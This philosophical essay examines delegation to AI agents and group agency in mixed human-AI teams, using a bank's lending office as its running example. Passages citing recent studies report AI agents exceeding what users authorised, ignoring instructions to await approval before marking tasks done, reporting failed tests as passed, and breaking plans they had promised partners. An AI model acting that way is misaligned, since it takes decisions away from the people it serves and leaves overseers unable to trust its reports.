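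A language model then found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 of the posts, or fewer than 3%. This percentage does not measure how common failures are, because people tend to post about unusual or annoying experiences and many of the forums were about programming. The researchers had also set the model to avoid false alarms, so in a test it missed about a third of the failures that human readers had identified.

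To better gauge how common failures are, the researchers gave 73 experienced users of AI agents a concrete scenario for each type and asked whether it had happened to them, how severe it was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures participants rated most severe were also those they rated hardest to notice. People who had not experienced a failure but thought it plausible rated it as harder to notice than people who had. Agents that kept running without making progress were among the most common problems and had received the least research. Exposure of sensitive information was the failure the fewest participants had experienced, yet it was one of only three with an established research community.

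These are opinions about what is noticeable, and the researchers did not test whether anyone would notice. People may also rate a failure as severe partly because it could go unnoticed for a long time. Still, participants could not report failures they had missed, so the problem may be worse than the ratings suggest. The study also cites Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often regretted delegating when an agent had gone beyond what they authorised, even if they rated the result a success. So people seem to care about authorisation for its own sake. But a principal who can't see that a delegate has exceeded its authority will have trouble saying which of its acts were hers.

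### When delegation has become substitution

Ferreira holds that an AI agent is a delegate if and only if someone has a mandate over it that they can revoke. By this standard, arrangement B remains delegation as long as the officers are allowed to lower the $20,000 limit. That seems too broad, because the officers might keep the right to change the limit long after they stop being in charge of small loans.

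The loan officers might no longer set the goal. Suppose they told the system to approve loans that customers would repay, and it measures this by whether customers miss a payment in the first six months. If the officers would object if they learned that it was rejecting good businesses with slow winters, the goal is still theirs and the system is pursuing it badly. If they have come to regard a good loan as whatever the system approves, the system in practice sets the goal, even though nobody decided that it should.

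The officers might also be unable to judge the results. This is not enough on its own, since most patients can't judge their surgeon's work either. But a patient can ask for a second opinion, so the officers are in a worse position if their only evidence that the system's loans are sound comes from the system itself.

Finally, they might be unable to resume doing the work themselves, which is different from being unable to undo past decisions. The bank can't easily recall money it has already lent, which is a reason to set strict limits beforehand, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend for any task with irreversible effects. But the officers could still decide the next application themselves if they remember how to assess one and have the time. If the office has since tripled its lending without hiring anyone, they probably don't have the time, even if the contract with the software company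 allows them to take over.

Keeping the goal seems to matter most, because it is what makes someone a principal. The other two matter because a principal who can't judge the work won't notice when it departs from her goal, and one who can't take the work back can do little about the departure. All three are matters of degree, and a bank could measure some of them, for example by having officers decide a sample of small loans again without the system.

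The chain of authorisation may remain complete on paper even when delegation turns into substitution. Suppose that in arrangement C an AI system refuses a bakery a loan. If the system is an agent, it refused the bakery on authority from the manager. If it is only a tool, the individualist has to say that the manager refused the bakery by installing the system, although she has never heard of the bakery. That is odd, but no odder than saying that I bought shares I have never heard of when my broker bought them for me.

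### Long chains and results that nobody authorised

Suppose head office asks for more lending to small businesses and fewer late payments. The manager tells the officers to give priority to customers who pay on time. An officer asks the AI system to favour applicants with a clear repayment record. The system divides the work among several AI agents and tells one to set aside any application with less than two years of accounts. Six months later, no new business in the town has received a loan.

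If the officer had told the system to consider every application in full, then the system exceeded its authority with the two-year rule, and we know which step went wrong. But each instruction may have been a reasonable reading of the one before, in which case nobody exceeded their authority and nobody authorised the exclusion of new businesses. An individualist can say that the exclusion was an unintended result of many authorised acts, as a traffic jam is an unintended result of many people driving to work, which nobody explains by supposing that some further agent wanted it.

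This is a good answer to the question of who acted, but we may also want to know who should be held accountable. The AI agent that set the files aside got its instructions from another AI system, so tracing them back one step doesn't lead to anyone we can hold accountable. Ferreira notes that the delegator of a subtask may not be the principal, so we have to trace the mandate all the way back to the bank, which requires records. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who compares AI agents to satellites that people launch and then forget, which can keep colliding with things when no one remembers whose they were. Spiegel's proposal to name a responsible person in advance would help. It would also help if AI agents stopped to ask when an instruction is permissible but ambiguous, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend. The agent in the example might have asked whether the two-year rule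 was meant for new businesses.

Arrangement D is a harder case because the office's pattern of lending keeps coming back, even after changes of staff and software. The members accepted their roles when they joined, but Ludwig's comparison with a contract does not help much, since the pattern is not in the fine print either.

The individualist can reply that traffic jams come back too. If a road narrows at a bridge, a jam will form there every morning, even if the drivers are different and the police cleared the jam the day before. The bridge and the drivers' ordinary aims are enough to explain this. In the office, the AI's summaries, the officers' workload and the manager's monthly review have the same role as the bridge. Anyone who takes over a post will respond to the same pressures, so a pattern can continue after every member of the office has been replaced without belonging to a group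 agent.

If this explanation is right, the pattern should disappear when the bank removes its causes, just as the jam would disappear if someone widened the bridge. The bank could stop putting repayment history at the top of the summaries, give officers more time for difficult files and change what the manager reviews. Individualism would be much harder to defend if the office then found some other way to keep two thirds of its money in short loans to shops that had borrowed before, even though no one in the office was trying to do so.

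## The view that an organised group can hold its own beliefs and goals

Christian List and Philip Pettit think individualism fails even for ordinary organisations. They argue that, to avoid contradicting itself, a court, firm or lending panel must sometimes hold a belief that most of its members reject. If they are right, we can't always predict what such a group will do by asking its members what they think it should do.

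### The argument from explanation

List gives a general argument for group agents in two premises. The first is that we cannot make sense of what certain organised groups do unless we treat them as agents. The second is that if we have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we are provisionally justified in assuming that it really has that property. It follows that we are provisionally justified in assuming that these groups really are agents.

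The second premise takes a principle that most people accept in physics and applies it to firms. We believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because we cannot explain certain events without them. This justification is provisional because a better theory might not need these properties, or we might find some special reason to distrust our current theory.

The first premise is partly an empirical claim about social science. Economists model a firm as a single agent that pursues profit, and scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' idea of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human being does. The argument doesn't extend to every collection of people, because treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing. But the members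 of a group agent need not agree. A political party, for example, can be an agent while its members fight over its direction.

The word "cannot" makes the first premise hard to defend. Economists treat firms as agents, but perhaps only because it saves time. List needs a reason to think that an explanation in terms of the members would leave something out, and he and Pettit try to provide one in their work on voting.

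### A loan panel that contradicts itself

Suppose the bank has a rule that it should grant a loan if and only if the applicant has sufficient income and valid collateral (property the bank could take if the applicant failed to repay). A panel of two officers, Ana and Ben, and an AI system judges each application. Their answers about a bakery's application are as follows.

| | Income suffices? | Collateral valid? | Loan due? |
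|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| AI system | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every member has applied the bank's rule correctly. Yet majorities hold that the income suffices, that the collateral is valid and that no loan is due, and under the rule these can't all be true. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and so whether the defendant is liable.

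Under the conclusion-based procedure, the panel would count only the votes on the loan itself and refuse the bakery. Under the premise-based procedure, it would count the votes on income and collateral, apply the rule to the results, and lend. The members' answers are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from those answers alone what the panel thinks.

List and Pettit also give an example in which a group's decision goes against the view of every member. Three employees who own their company are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so if they decide by taking a majority vote on each one, the company will buy the device.

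A group can run into the same problem over several months. List and Pettit imagine a party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it can't treat whether to cut other spending as a new question, even if most members would like to. A lending office that has to treat similar customers alike faces much the same constraint.

Goals can conflict in this way too. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) notes that accepting a proposition can mean wanting it to be true instead of believing it. A majority of the panel might want to lend more to new businesses, and a different majority might want to reduce late payments, while most members oppose pursuing both.

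### The impossibility theorem

A group might hope to avoid the dilemma by replacing majority voting with some other rule. List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules has the same problem. Their theorem concerns groups of two or more members who have to judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. A rule takes each member's judgments and produces the group's. List and Pettit set these conditions:

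- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational in the sense given in the last condition below.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
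- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are complete (for each proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

No rule satisfies all of these conditions, as the loan panel shows. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of members who accept a proposition can matter, so the panel must treat propositions with equal support alike. Two members accept that the income suffices, two accept that the collateral is valid, and two accept that the requirements are not both met. The panel must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to hold that the income is too low, that the collateral is invalid and that both requirements are met, which is also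 a contradiction.

A similar case exists for any larger panel with an odd number of members. If the number is even, a tied vote is enough, because a proposition and its negation then have equal support.

Later work strengthened the result. List reports that if we give up anonymity and keep the other conditions, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which one member's judgments always become the group's. Majority voting is consistent when a panel has only one yes-or-no question to answer. It can produce inconsistent judgments when the agenda includes three or more claims that cannot all be true together, but where the rest could be true if any one were dropped.

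The theorem applies to AI members as much as to human ones. It assumes that each member is perfectly rational, which neither people nor language models always are. But if perfectly rational members can produce a contradictory group, less rational ones can too.

A group that wants to stay consistent therefore has to give something up. List and Pettit describe several options. Members could talk until their views are closer together, which weakens universal domain. They don't have to agree fully, as long as they can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is at one end and everyone who says no is at the other. With an odd number of members, the majority's judgments will then match those of the member in the middle, and so will be consistent. Ana, Ben and the AI system can't be lined up this way.

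The group could instead give up anonymity and let one person decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict, as company directors often do. It could leave some questions open, although a lending panel has to give the bakery an answer. Or it could give up systematicity, as the premise-based procedure does, by settling certain questions first and accepting whatever follows from them.

This last option gives the strongest support to the view that groups have beliefs of their own. A premise-based panel lends to the bakery even though two of its three members think it shouldn't, so someone who knew only each member's view on the loan would predict the wrong decision. List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency and Supervenience* that a rational group's judgment on one proposition has to depend on its members' whole sets of judgments across many propositions, not just that one. The members' judgments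 and the procedure together still determine what the group thinks, and List accordingly describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations in *Group agency and social ontology*.

List and Pettit's view therefore suggests that we should look in a real organisation for decisions that most members would reject if asked about them directly, but that the group makes anyway because they follow from other things it has accepted. We should also check whether the group stands by those decisions in the next case.

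### Whether the group's beliefs are fictions

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) accepts the theorem but denies that it gives us any reason to believe in group agents. Moen holds that we should ascribe no more of a mind to anything than we need to understand its behaviour. List and Pettit compare explaining a group through its members to explaining a person through neurons. Moen objects that neurons don't plan around one another, whereas the members of a panel know how the procedure works and can use it to get what they want.

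One way to manipulate the panel's decision is to control the agenda. Whoever decides whether the panel votes on the loan or on its two requirements also decides whether the bakery gets the money. Another way is to vote strategically. Suppose the panel uses the premise-based procedure and Ben mainly wants to stop the loan. He can say the income is too low, although he believes it is enough. The AI system also says it is too low, so the panel refuses. If Ben answers honestly and the loan goes through, Moen infers that he cared more about the panel getting the income question right than about stopping the loan. Moen cites results in voting theory according to which, with three or more possible outcomes, someone can manipulate any procedure that isn't a dictatorship.

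Strategic voting can also give a group beliefs that none of its members hold. Every member might know that the bakery's income suffices, and the panel might still conclude that it doesn't, because two members voted that way to block the loan. Someone who thought of the panel as a single agent would wonder how it had missed such plain evidence until they looked at the members' motives.

Moen sets out and then rejects Pettit's reply to the general charge that group agents are fictions. Pettit distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a group agent a fiction. They may mean that "the panel believes" is a figure of speech for what its members believe. They may mean, as Thomas Hobbes did, that a group speaks only through a representative or through the voice of its majority. Or they may mean that treating the group as an agent is only a useful model.

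Pettit answers the first two with the discursive dilemma. The majority of the loan panel has no consistent view of the bakery, so "the panel believes" can't just mean "the majority believes", and Hobbes was wrong to think that the majority could always speak for the group. Pettit answers the third with Dennett's intentional stance. If we can reliably interpret a group as having beliefs and goals, then those beliefs and goals are not fictional.

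The reply to Hobbes succeeds, and Moen accepts that a group's beliefs can't always be those of its majority. The reply about useful models is weaker, because it depends on Dennett's account of belief, which even List doesn't fully accept. A fictionalist can agree that the interpretation works but say that the members' choices explain why.

But Moen's own explanation is a little too easy, because we can always find a preference that fits the outcome afterwards. If the panel lends, we can say that whoever set the agenda cared most about the income question, and if it refuses, that they cared most about the loan. We need separate evidence of what people wanted. Moen admits that an agenda setter might follow a procedure on principle instead of exploiting it. And if the officers answer honestly, under a procedure they inherited from people who had never heard of the bakery, nobody's wishes about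 the bakery explain why it got the loan.

Moen is probably right about many small committees whose members have a lot at stake. A bank could test this by changing what the officers gain from an approval, for instance by dropping a bonus for new loans. If their answers about income and collateral then change, they were probably voting strategically; if not, the procedure explains more of the committee's decision.

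Even then, the panel might not be much of an agent, since a spreadsheet could also count the votes on two requirements and print a consistent decision. The case is stronger when members notice that a new decision conflicts with an earlier one and discuss which one the group should give up. List and Pettit regard people who do this as parts of a group mind that reflects on its own beliefs. Moen replies that all of the reflecting still happens in the members' heads. That is true, but it counts against group agents only if an agent cannot have other agents as parts, which is the point in dispute.

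### Several copies of one model

An AI system can join such a panel if it can make judgments, and unlike a person, it can fill several seats at once. If three of a panel's five members are copies of one model that always vote alike, the panel will always decide as the model would. The rule still satisfies anonymity because every vote counts equally. The dilemma never arises as long as the model's own judgments are consistent, but only because the model decides every question, much as a dictator would. "The panel believes that the loan is due" then means only that the model believes it, so List and Pettit's argument gives us no reason to add a further agent.

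Copies can have great influence without being a majority. Suppose two copies that always vote the same way sit on a panel of five, and the three officers vote independently, each as likely to say yes as no. The copies lose only if all three officers vote against them, so they are on the winning side seven times out of eight. If all five members voted independently, each would be on the winning side eleven times out of sixteen.

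Copies don't always agree, since a model's output is partly random and a bank could give each copy different instructions. But buying models from different companies does not guarantee independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar methods of training models to be helpful.

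Shared errors undermine the usual reason for having a panel. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven families of models and found that their votes contained about as much information as two independent votes. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single judge.

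*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result from a test of fifteen models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Discussion may not make the members more independent. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) had AI agents built on the same model discuss an issue, and found that the majority usually ended up with the view the model gave when asked directly. In one set of cases that the model could judge correctly when given all the facts, discussion led the group to the wrong conclusion 19.2% of the time, which the study attributes to facts getting lost during the discussion.

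In those cases the group's judgment differed from what a member would have concluded alone, but this is little evidence of a group mind. A message whispered from person to person around a table also ends up different from what anyone meant to say. List and Pettit require that the difference arise because the group is keeping its judgments consistent with one another.

All of these experiments used panels made up only of AI systems. Adding officers to a panel should bring in some independent judgment, but less if the officers all rely on the same AI summary and so share its mistakes.

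### An AI system that drafts the questions

An AI system can also affect the outcome without having a vote. Suppose the bank has one prepare the panel's answer form. If the only question on the form is whether to lend, the bakery gets nothing. The bakery gets its loan if the form has separate questions about income and collateral and the panel applies the bank's rule to its answers. The system might also split the income question into whether the bakery earns enough now and whether its earnings are steady, and a majority might answer yes to one and no to the other.

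AI systems already do some work of this kind in public debate. *Agora* (2026) cites a list of eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies, from helping to set the agenda to writing statements that everyone can accept. It also cites a worry that AI summaries of public opinion could concentrate too much power over how to interpret what people said.

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, shows how this can happen. It reads the participants' opinions and drafts a group statement, then revises it in response to their criticisms. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), it helped people find common ground better than human mediators did, and the groups ended up less divided. Its first drafts, based only on the opinions, gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers. Its revisions tended to give minority views more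 weight than their numbers warranted. Whether or not that was desirable, the machine changed how much some people's opinions counted, even though it was not a member of the group.

Moen explains the outcome by pointing to the person who controls the agenda. That works well if head office chose the two-question form because it wanted more approvals. It also works if the AI system has a goal of its own that approvals would serve, in which case one member or servant of the group controls the rest. But a language model might split the question in two only because many forms in its training data did so. Then no preference, human or artificial, may explain why the bakery got its loan. This leaves a gap in Moen's explanation, but it doesn't follow that the panel wanted to lend. The form's layout could be a cause that nobody chose for its effects, like the narrow bridge in the traffic jam.

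AI members may also be less able than people to vote strategically. If a system receives the accounts and the collateral in separate requests and doesn't know that they belong to the same application, it can't slant its answer about one to influence the loan decision. Such a system is closer to a neuron than Ben is, so Moen's objection to the comparison is weaker in its case. But an AI agent that sees the whole file and has instructions to keep losses low could well do what Ben did.

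### Three criteria for mixed groups

List and Pettit developed their theory with human members in mind. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), by a philosopher at Zhejiang University, proposes three criteria for groups that combine people and AI systems. The first is goal alignment, meaning that the parts share a unified set of goals that guides what they do together. The second is functional complementarity, meaning that people and AI contribute different abilities and together achieve what neither could alone. For example, a doctor understands a patient's circumstances, while an AI system finds patterns in thousands of scans. The third is stable interactivity, meaning that they keep working together reliably, adapt to each other and recover from errors.

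None of these requires the AI to be conscious. Critics object that an AI system without lived experience can't truly understand the people it works with and so can only be their tool. The paper replies that a radiologist and an AI system can adapt to each other without sharing any experience. The radiologist learns what the system's confidence levels mean and where it tends to go wrong, and the system improves with feedback. This fairly answers the demand for shared experience, but it doesn't show that the system is more than a tool, because some tools adapt to their users too.

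A delivery driver uses a navigation system that learns which streets she prefers. Both work towards delivering the parcels. The system tracks traffic, and she knows which customers leave the gate locked. They have worked together for years, and when she takes a wrong turn, the system finds a new route. They seem to meet all three criteria, yet it would be odd to call them a group agent, because the goals are hers and the system helps her pursue them.

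The paper tries to exclude such cases, partly to avoid cognitive bloat, by distinguishing constitutive from instrumental contributions. A component is constitutive only if it is inseparable from the way the whole system processes information and the system can't do without it. A calculator's help is only instrumental. This distinction excludes a search engine that a scholar uses now and then, but air traffic controllers at a busy airport depend on radar for nearly everything they do, and radar is still a tool. The paper acknowledges that the deeper integration it has in mind is still very hard to measure.

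The criteria also exclude some groups that List and Pettit would include. Three judges with the same training and abilities can make up a court, so a group agent doesn't need members with complementary skills. It doesn't need a unified set of goals either, if a political party can be an agent while its members disagree about its purpose.

The paper's main example is a flood rescue by human operators and autonomous drones. They have to choose between evacuating people and dealing with a fire near some buildings, and the AI puts evacuation first, departing from the standard plan. The paper presents this as agency of the whole system. But as described, the AI made the choice, and a delegate with some discretion could have done the same.

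The paper's discussion of stable interactivity takes a more useful requirement from List and Pettit, that a group agent's beliefs should be consistent and its actions should fit its goals. This helps distinguish the loan panel from the driver. If the navigation system recommends turning left and the driver thinks right is better, she decides, and there is no further question about what the two of them believe. When Ben and the AI system disagree about the bakery's collateral, neither can settle the matter alone. The procedure determines what the panel accepts, and the panel must then decide on the loan accordingly.

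A bank could therefore learn a lot from cases where its officers and its AI systems disagree. If the officers' judgment always prevails, the AI is probably augmenting their work. If the AI's output always prevails, the AI has in effect taken over the decisions. If neither reliably prevails, and what the group has already accepted best predicts the outcome, List and Pettit's theory fits much better.

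Arrangement D is not a clear case of this kind. Nobody in the office voted on its recurring lending pattern, so there is no collective judgment to compare with the members' own. List's argument from explanation could still apply, since it doesn't require a group to form its goals in a particular way. But it would apply only if the individualist's explanation, that each member is responding to local pressures, failed.

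## The view that a group must be able to commit itself and answer for its acts

A lending panel can keep its judgments consistent and still be unable to make a promise. Suppose the panel sends a bakery a letter on Monday saying it will get a loan. On Wednesday head office changes the rules, and on Thursday the panel correctly applies the new rules and refuses the loan. When the baker complains, nobody at the bank can tell her whether Monday's letter bound anyone. Some philosophers think such a panel lacks something essential to acting as a group. Some of them think it lacks a tie among its members, such as a commitment or a shared intention. Philip Pettit looks instead at whether the group can give its word to outsiders and keep it.

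### Joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert begins with personal decisions. In an example from *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert 2015), Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and criticises herself when she notices. Her decision commits her, even if she made it on a whim, but she can cancel it by changing her mind. In a joint commitment, two or more people commit themselves together, and normally none of them can cancel it alone.

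People create a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, and it is common knowledge among them that they have all done so. If Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says "Yes! Let's", that is enough to commit them. They must then act "as a body", which means behaving as far as possible like a single agent with the goal of dancing. People can also jointly commit to a belief. If Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty must not look amazed when he tells her he is about to prove an important theorem, whatever she privately thinks.

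Joint commitment also gives each person the standing to demand that the others do their part and to rebuke them if they don't. If Anna and Marco have agreed to wait for Roberta and Marco starts to leave, Anna can demand that he stay. A robber with a gun can force you to hand over your money but has no standing to demand it. Gilbert argues that such rights come with every agreement, and that joint commitment explains them best. She argues that the harm we do when we let down people who rely on us can't explain these rights, because reliance usually accompanies an agreement but is not part of it.

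Joint commitment is at most one of the things a group needs to be an agent, because two people dancing together are jointly committed but are not a group agent in the sense used here. Gilbert calls jointly committed people a "plural subject", but she does not mean that they form a new centre of consciousness.

An AI member would have to express readiness, keep to what it had agreed, and treat the others' demands as obligations to them. Language models can easily produce the words but have more trouble keeping to them. *CooperBench* (2026) analysed the failures of coding agents that had to work with a partner, and found that agents built on five different models told each other their plans and then often did not do what they had promised. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real working sessions, describes similar trouble between agents and people. Some developers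 told an agent to mark tasks as done only after they had approved them, but it ignored the instruction even after repeated complaints. Other agents reported that failed tests had passed.

Unreliability doesn't prove that AI systems can't commit themselves, since people also break promises they have made. For Gilbert's account, it matters more that complaints sometimes had no effect. *AECP* (2026), a protocol for teams of coding agents, records what each agent has committed to and checks its work against the record. This should make the agents more dependable, but it doesn't show that they recognise anyone's right to complain, because the checks can work whether or not they do.

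The officers in arrangement B can also stop delegating whenever they like, without the AI system's agreement, whereas one party normally can't end a joint commitment alone. Gilbert allows the parties to agree in advance that one of them may end it, but the officers probably never agreed to anything with the system, only with the bank to use it.

### Interlocking intentions

Michael Bratman explains joint action through ordinary individual plans. Suppose Ana and Ben intend to clear a backlog of loan applications together. On Bratman's account, each of them intends that they clear it, and intends that this happen partly because of the other's intention. Their detailed plans must also fit together. Ana may prefer to start with the oldest files and Ben with the largest, as long as some way of doing the work suits both plans. All of this must be common knowledge between them.

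Their intentions interlock because each refers to the other's. If Ana locked Ben in the office until he had done his half, she would intend that the two of them clear the backlog, but she would bypass his intention. Bratman does not require mutual obligations, so on his view two people can sing a duet even if each has warned the other that they might stop at any moment. Gilbert would find this case awkward, since neither singer seems to have given up the right to leave.

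An AI member would need an intention about what the group does, as well as about its own task. It would also have to work out what its partners intend and adjust its plans to theirs. We can test much of this. The agents in *CooperBench* often failed to anticipate what their partners were doing. In the typical case, according to *AECP*, an agent hears about a partner's changes but does not account for them in its own work.

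A later experiment, reported in *Trilemma* (2026), gave more mixed results. AI agents represented data scientists who were dividing up tasks. Alice and Carol each privately wanted to avoid working with Bob, but their agents had not discussed this. *Trilemma* reports a search of the two agents' messages in 88 runs with the model GLM-5.3-Flash. Most runs contained only plain negotiation over who would give up a claim to a task. The paper describes four runs in which the agents reasoned about each other to varying depths. In two of these, each agent told the other that it had a reason to avoid the task that was unrelated to the work, and they agreed to go to the manager together. In the other two, neither agent acted on the possibility that the other was also trying to avoid Bob. So present systems can sometimes form something like interlocking plans, but in this setting they rarely did.

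Bratman's conditions may be too strict for joint action in general, since small children play together long before they can reason about one another's intentions as those conditions require. Butterfill and Pacherie (2020) describe simpler forms of joint action that require less than a shared intention. An AI system that fails Bratman's conditions might still act jointly with people in these simpler ways. But acting jointly is not enough to make a group an agent, as the example of the human chain on the beach shows.

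### We-intentions

John Searle holds that no combination of individual intentions is enough for people to act together. He imagines business graduates who all believe that they will help humanity most by pursuing their own selfish interests. In one version, each does so independently, knowing that the others will do the same. In another, they make a pact to help humanity together by this method. The graduates behave the same way in both versions, but only those with the pact are acting together. Searle concludes that they have a different kind of intention, of the form "we intend", which exists in each member's head and cannot be broken down into "I intend" plus beliefs about the others.

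By this standard, the officers do not carry out arrangement D together. Each contributes to the pattern of lending, as each graduate in the first version contributes to human welfare, but nobody has a we-intention to maintain it.

On Searle's account, an AI member would need we-intentions of its own. Searle also argued that running a program is never enough for real understanding, however well the program converses. If that is right, no present AI system has intentions just because of the program it runs, and no test of its behaviour could show otherwise. Anyone who accepts Dennett's view of belief will take this as a reason to reject Searle's requirement. The experiments on coding agents cannot settle the disagreement.

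Seumas Miller also doubts that robots could have we-intentions, but thinks joint action is possible without such intentions. *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (Miller 2025) gives the example of two men lifting a piano onto a truck. Each man's own end is to get the piano onto the truck, and each depends on the other to achieve it. Two robots, or a man and a robot, could lift the same piano and adjust to each other as they went. Miller calls this a "joint doing" because a robot has only a function that someone programmed into it, not an end.

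Miller accepts that robots could fill simple roles, such as moving furniture around a warehouse. A police officer's role is different because it comes with moral rights and duties. It may also require someone to decide what a vague goal means in new circumstances, as Allied leaders had to decide what would count as winning the Second World War. AI agents now interpret vague instructions all the time, so the point about vague goals is weaker than it was for the robots Miller had in mind. But they do so to pursue goals that other people gave them, so Miller could still call them instruments. Miller's doubts about full joint action with robots rest largely on the claim that robots are not moral agents, and also on the claim that they have no beliefs or intentions.

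Raimo Tuomela's version of the we-intention may be easier for an AI system to satisfy. Tuomela distinguishes acting with others for private reasons from acting in the "we-mode", where members reason from the group's point of view. An officer in the we-mode asks what the office's goal requires of its members, rather than what would suit her given what her colleagues will probably do. *Responsibility of Groups* applies this account to blame and holds that a well-functioning we-mode group can generally bear responsibility. It compares members' we-mode attitudes to those of an actor in a play.

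Perhaps an AI system could play the part of an office member without holding the office's goal itself, as an actor can play Hamlet without wanting revenge on anyone. A bank can instruct a language model to reason about what that goal requires. But an actor also has attitudes outside the play. An officer can likewise ask whether the office's goal is worth pursuing, and *Responsibility of Groups* takes human members to have minds of their own apart from their roles. It is disputed whether an AI system has any such attitudes apart from the part it plays.

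### Pettit's test by engagement

We often cannot check the intentions of a large organisation's members. Pettit argues that we instead recognise group agents by dealing with them. *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* distinguishes evidence of how a system interacts with its impersonal surroundings from evidence of how it interacts with other people. Watching a cat hunt, which gives evidence of the first kind, is enough to show that the cat is an agent. Pettit holds that only interpersonal evidence can establish a group's agency in practice, though that evidence may be indirect.

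The lending office shows why this is plausible. A group affects its surroundings only through its members and equipment, so we can usually suspect that they explain any pattern in what it does. The individualist explained the office's pattern of loans this way, comparing it to a traffic jam. A bank is harder to explain this way if it makes a promise, keeps it after the person who made it has left, and accepts criticism when it fails.

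Pettit lists five elements of group agency. The group pursues its purposes flexibly, its members go along with this, they authorise a voice to speak for it, they construct what that voice says, and the group can commit itself. Suppose the baker asks whether the bank will hold an interest rate for sixty days. Someone must have the authority to answer. The answer has to fit with what the bank has already said, so members can't always decide it by majority vote. The rest of the bank, including people who have never heard of the baker, then has to act on it. If the rate rises after thirty days and the baker complains, the bank might restore the old rate, or admit that it broke its word and compensate her. If it usually did neither, its promises would mean very little.

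Pettit concludes that all the group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments, as individual people can, and that they are more than fronts for their members. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such an agent could begin. According to Pettit, a collection of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. But undertaking something is an action, so the group would apparently have to be an agent already. A natural reply is that the founders act jointly, as individuals with interlocking intentions, and the group becomes an agent only once the procedures they set up are working. This seems right for a new club. In a mixed group, head office might install the procedures without consulting the members, and then the explanation of how the group becomes an agent depends more on Pettit's requirement that the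 members go along with them.

A mixed group may also speak through an AI system. A chatbot could discuss the baker's complaint fluently and apologise for the rise in her rate without influencing what the bank charges, so the quality of the conversation is poor evidence that the bank is an agent. A sample of the chatbot's commitments would be more useful, because it could show how many the bank honoured and whether the bank made good on the rest once customers pointed them out. AI could also help a group keep its word, for example by reminding every officer what the bank has promised each customer.

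If we asked the manager of the office in arrangement D why two thirds of its money goes to shops that have borrowed before, she would probably say that the office has no such policy. Nobody with the authority to speak for the office would accept the pattern as its goal. So the office does not have that goal by Pettit's test, although it may be an agent with other goals that it acknowledges. If the manager looked at the figures and promised more loans to new businesses, a change in the lending would be some evidence that the office can commit itself, but if the old pattern came back, her promise would have committed only her.

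### Whether a mixed group can be to blame

For many years, Britain's National Health Service gave patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. Many people contributed, but each person's share of the blame may be small. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* (2024), holds that only the British state was fully culpable for harm on that scale. Would this still be true if AI systems had done many of these people's jobs?

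Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters, which a dog lacks. A company made up of people can have this grasp through its members, just as it builds planes through them. They can recognise that they were wrong to cut corners, and the company can act on this by hiring more experienced safety inspectors. Many philosophers think present AI systems have no such grasp. Even if they are right, a company that replaces some of its staff with AI can still get it from the people who remain. But Storrs-Fox adds that an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply its moral grasp to that act, and that a mixed group can do this only if people play an appropriate part in bringing the act about.

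Having people somewhere in the group is therefore not enough. Suppose the AI systems in arrangement C refuse every applicant from a poor district. The manager knows right from wrong, but if she sees only monthly figures on late payments, she cannot apply that knowledge to the refusals. If she gets a list of refusals by district, has time to read it and can overturn them, the office is much more plausibly culpable. That would be true even if she never opened the list, because the condition concerns what the office was able to do. An officer who has to sign two hundred refusals in an afternoon is a harder case, because she approves each one but can hardly consider whether it is fair. Storrs-Fox leaves open which roles people would need to fill.

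A company may still be culpable if it tries to use this argument to avoid blame by keeping people away from decisions that might turn out badly. Organising a company that way is also an act. If people at the bank chose the arrangement knowing what it might lead to, the bank may be culpable for that choice, even if it is not culpable for each refusal. Storrs-Fox also argues that regulators often have reason to require AI agents to act only as members of well-structured mixed groups, as far as possible, because such groups can be responsible for what their AI members do.

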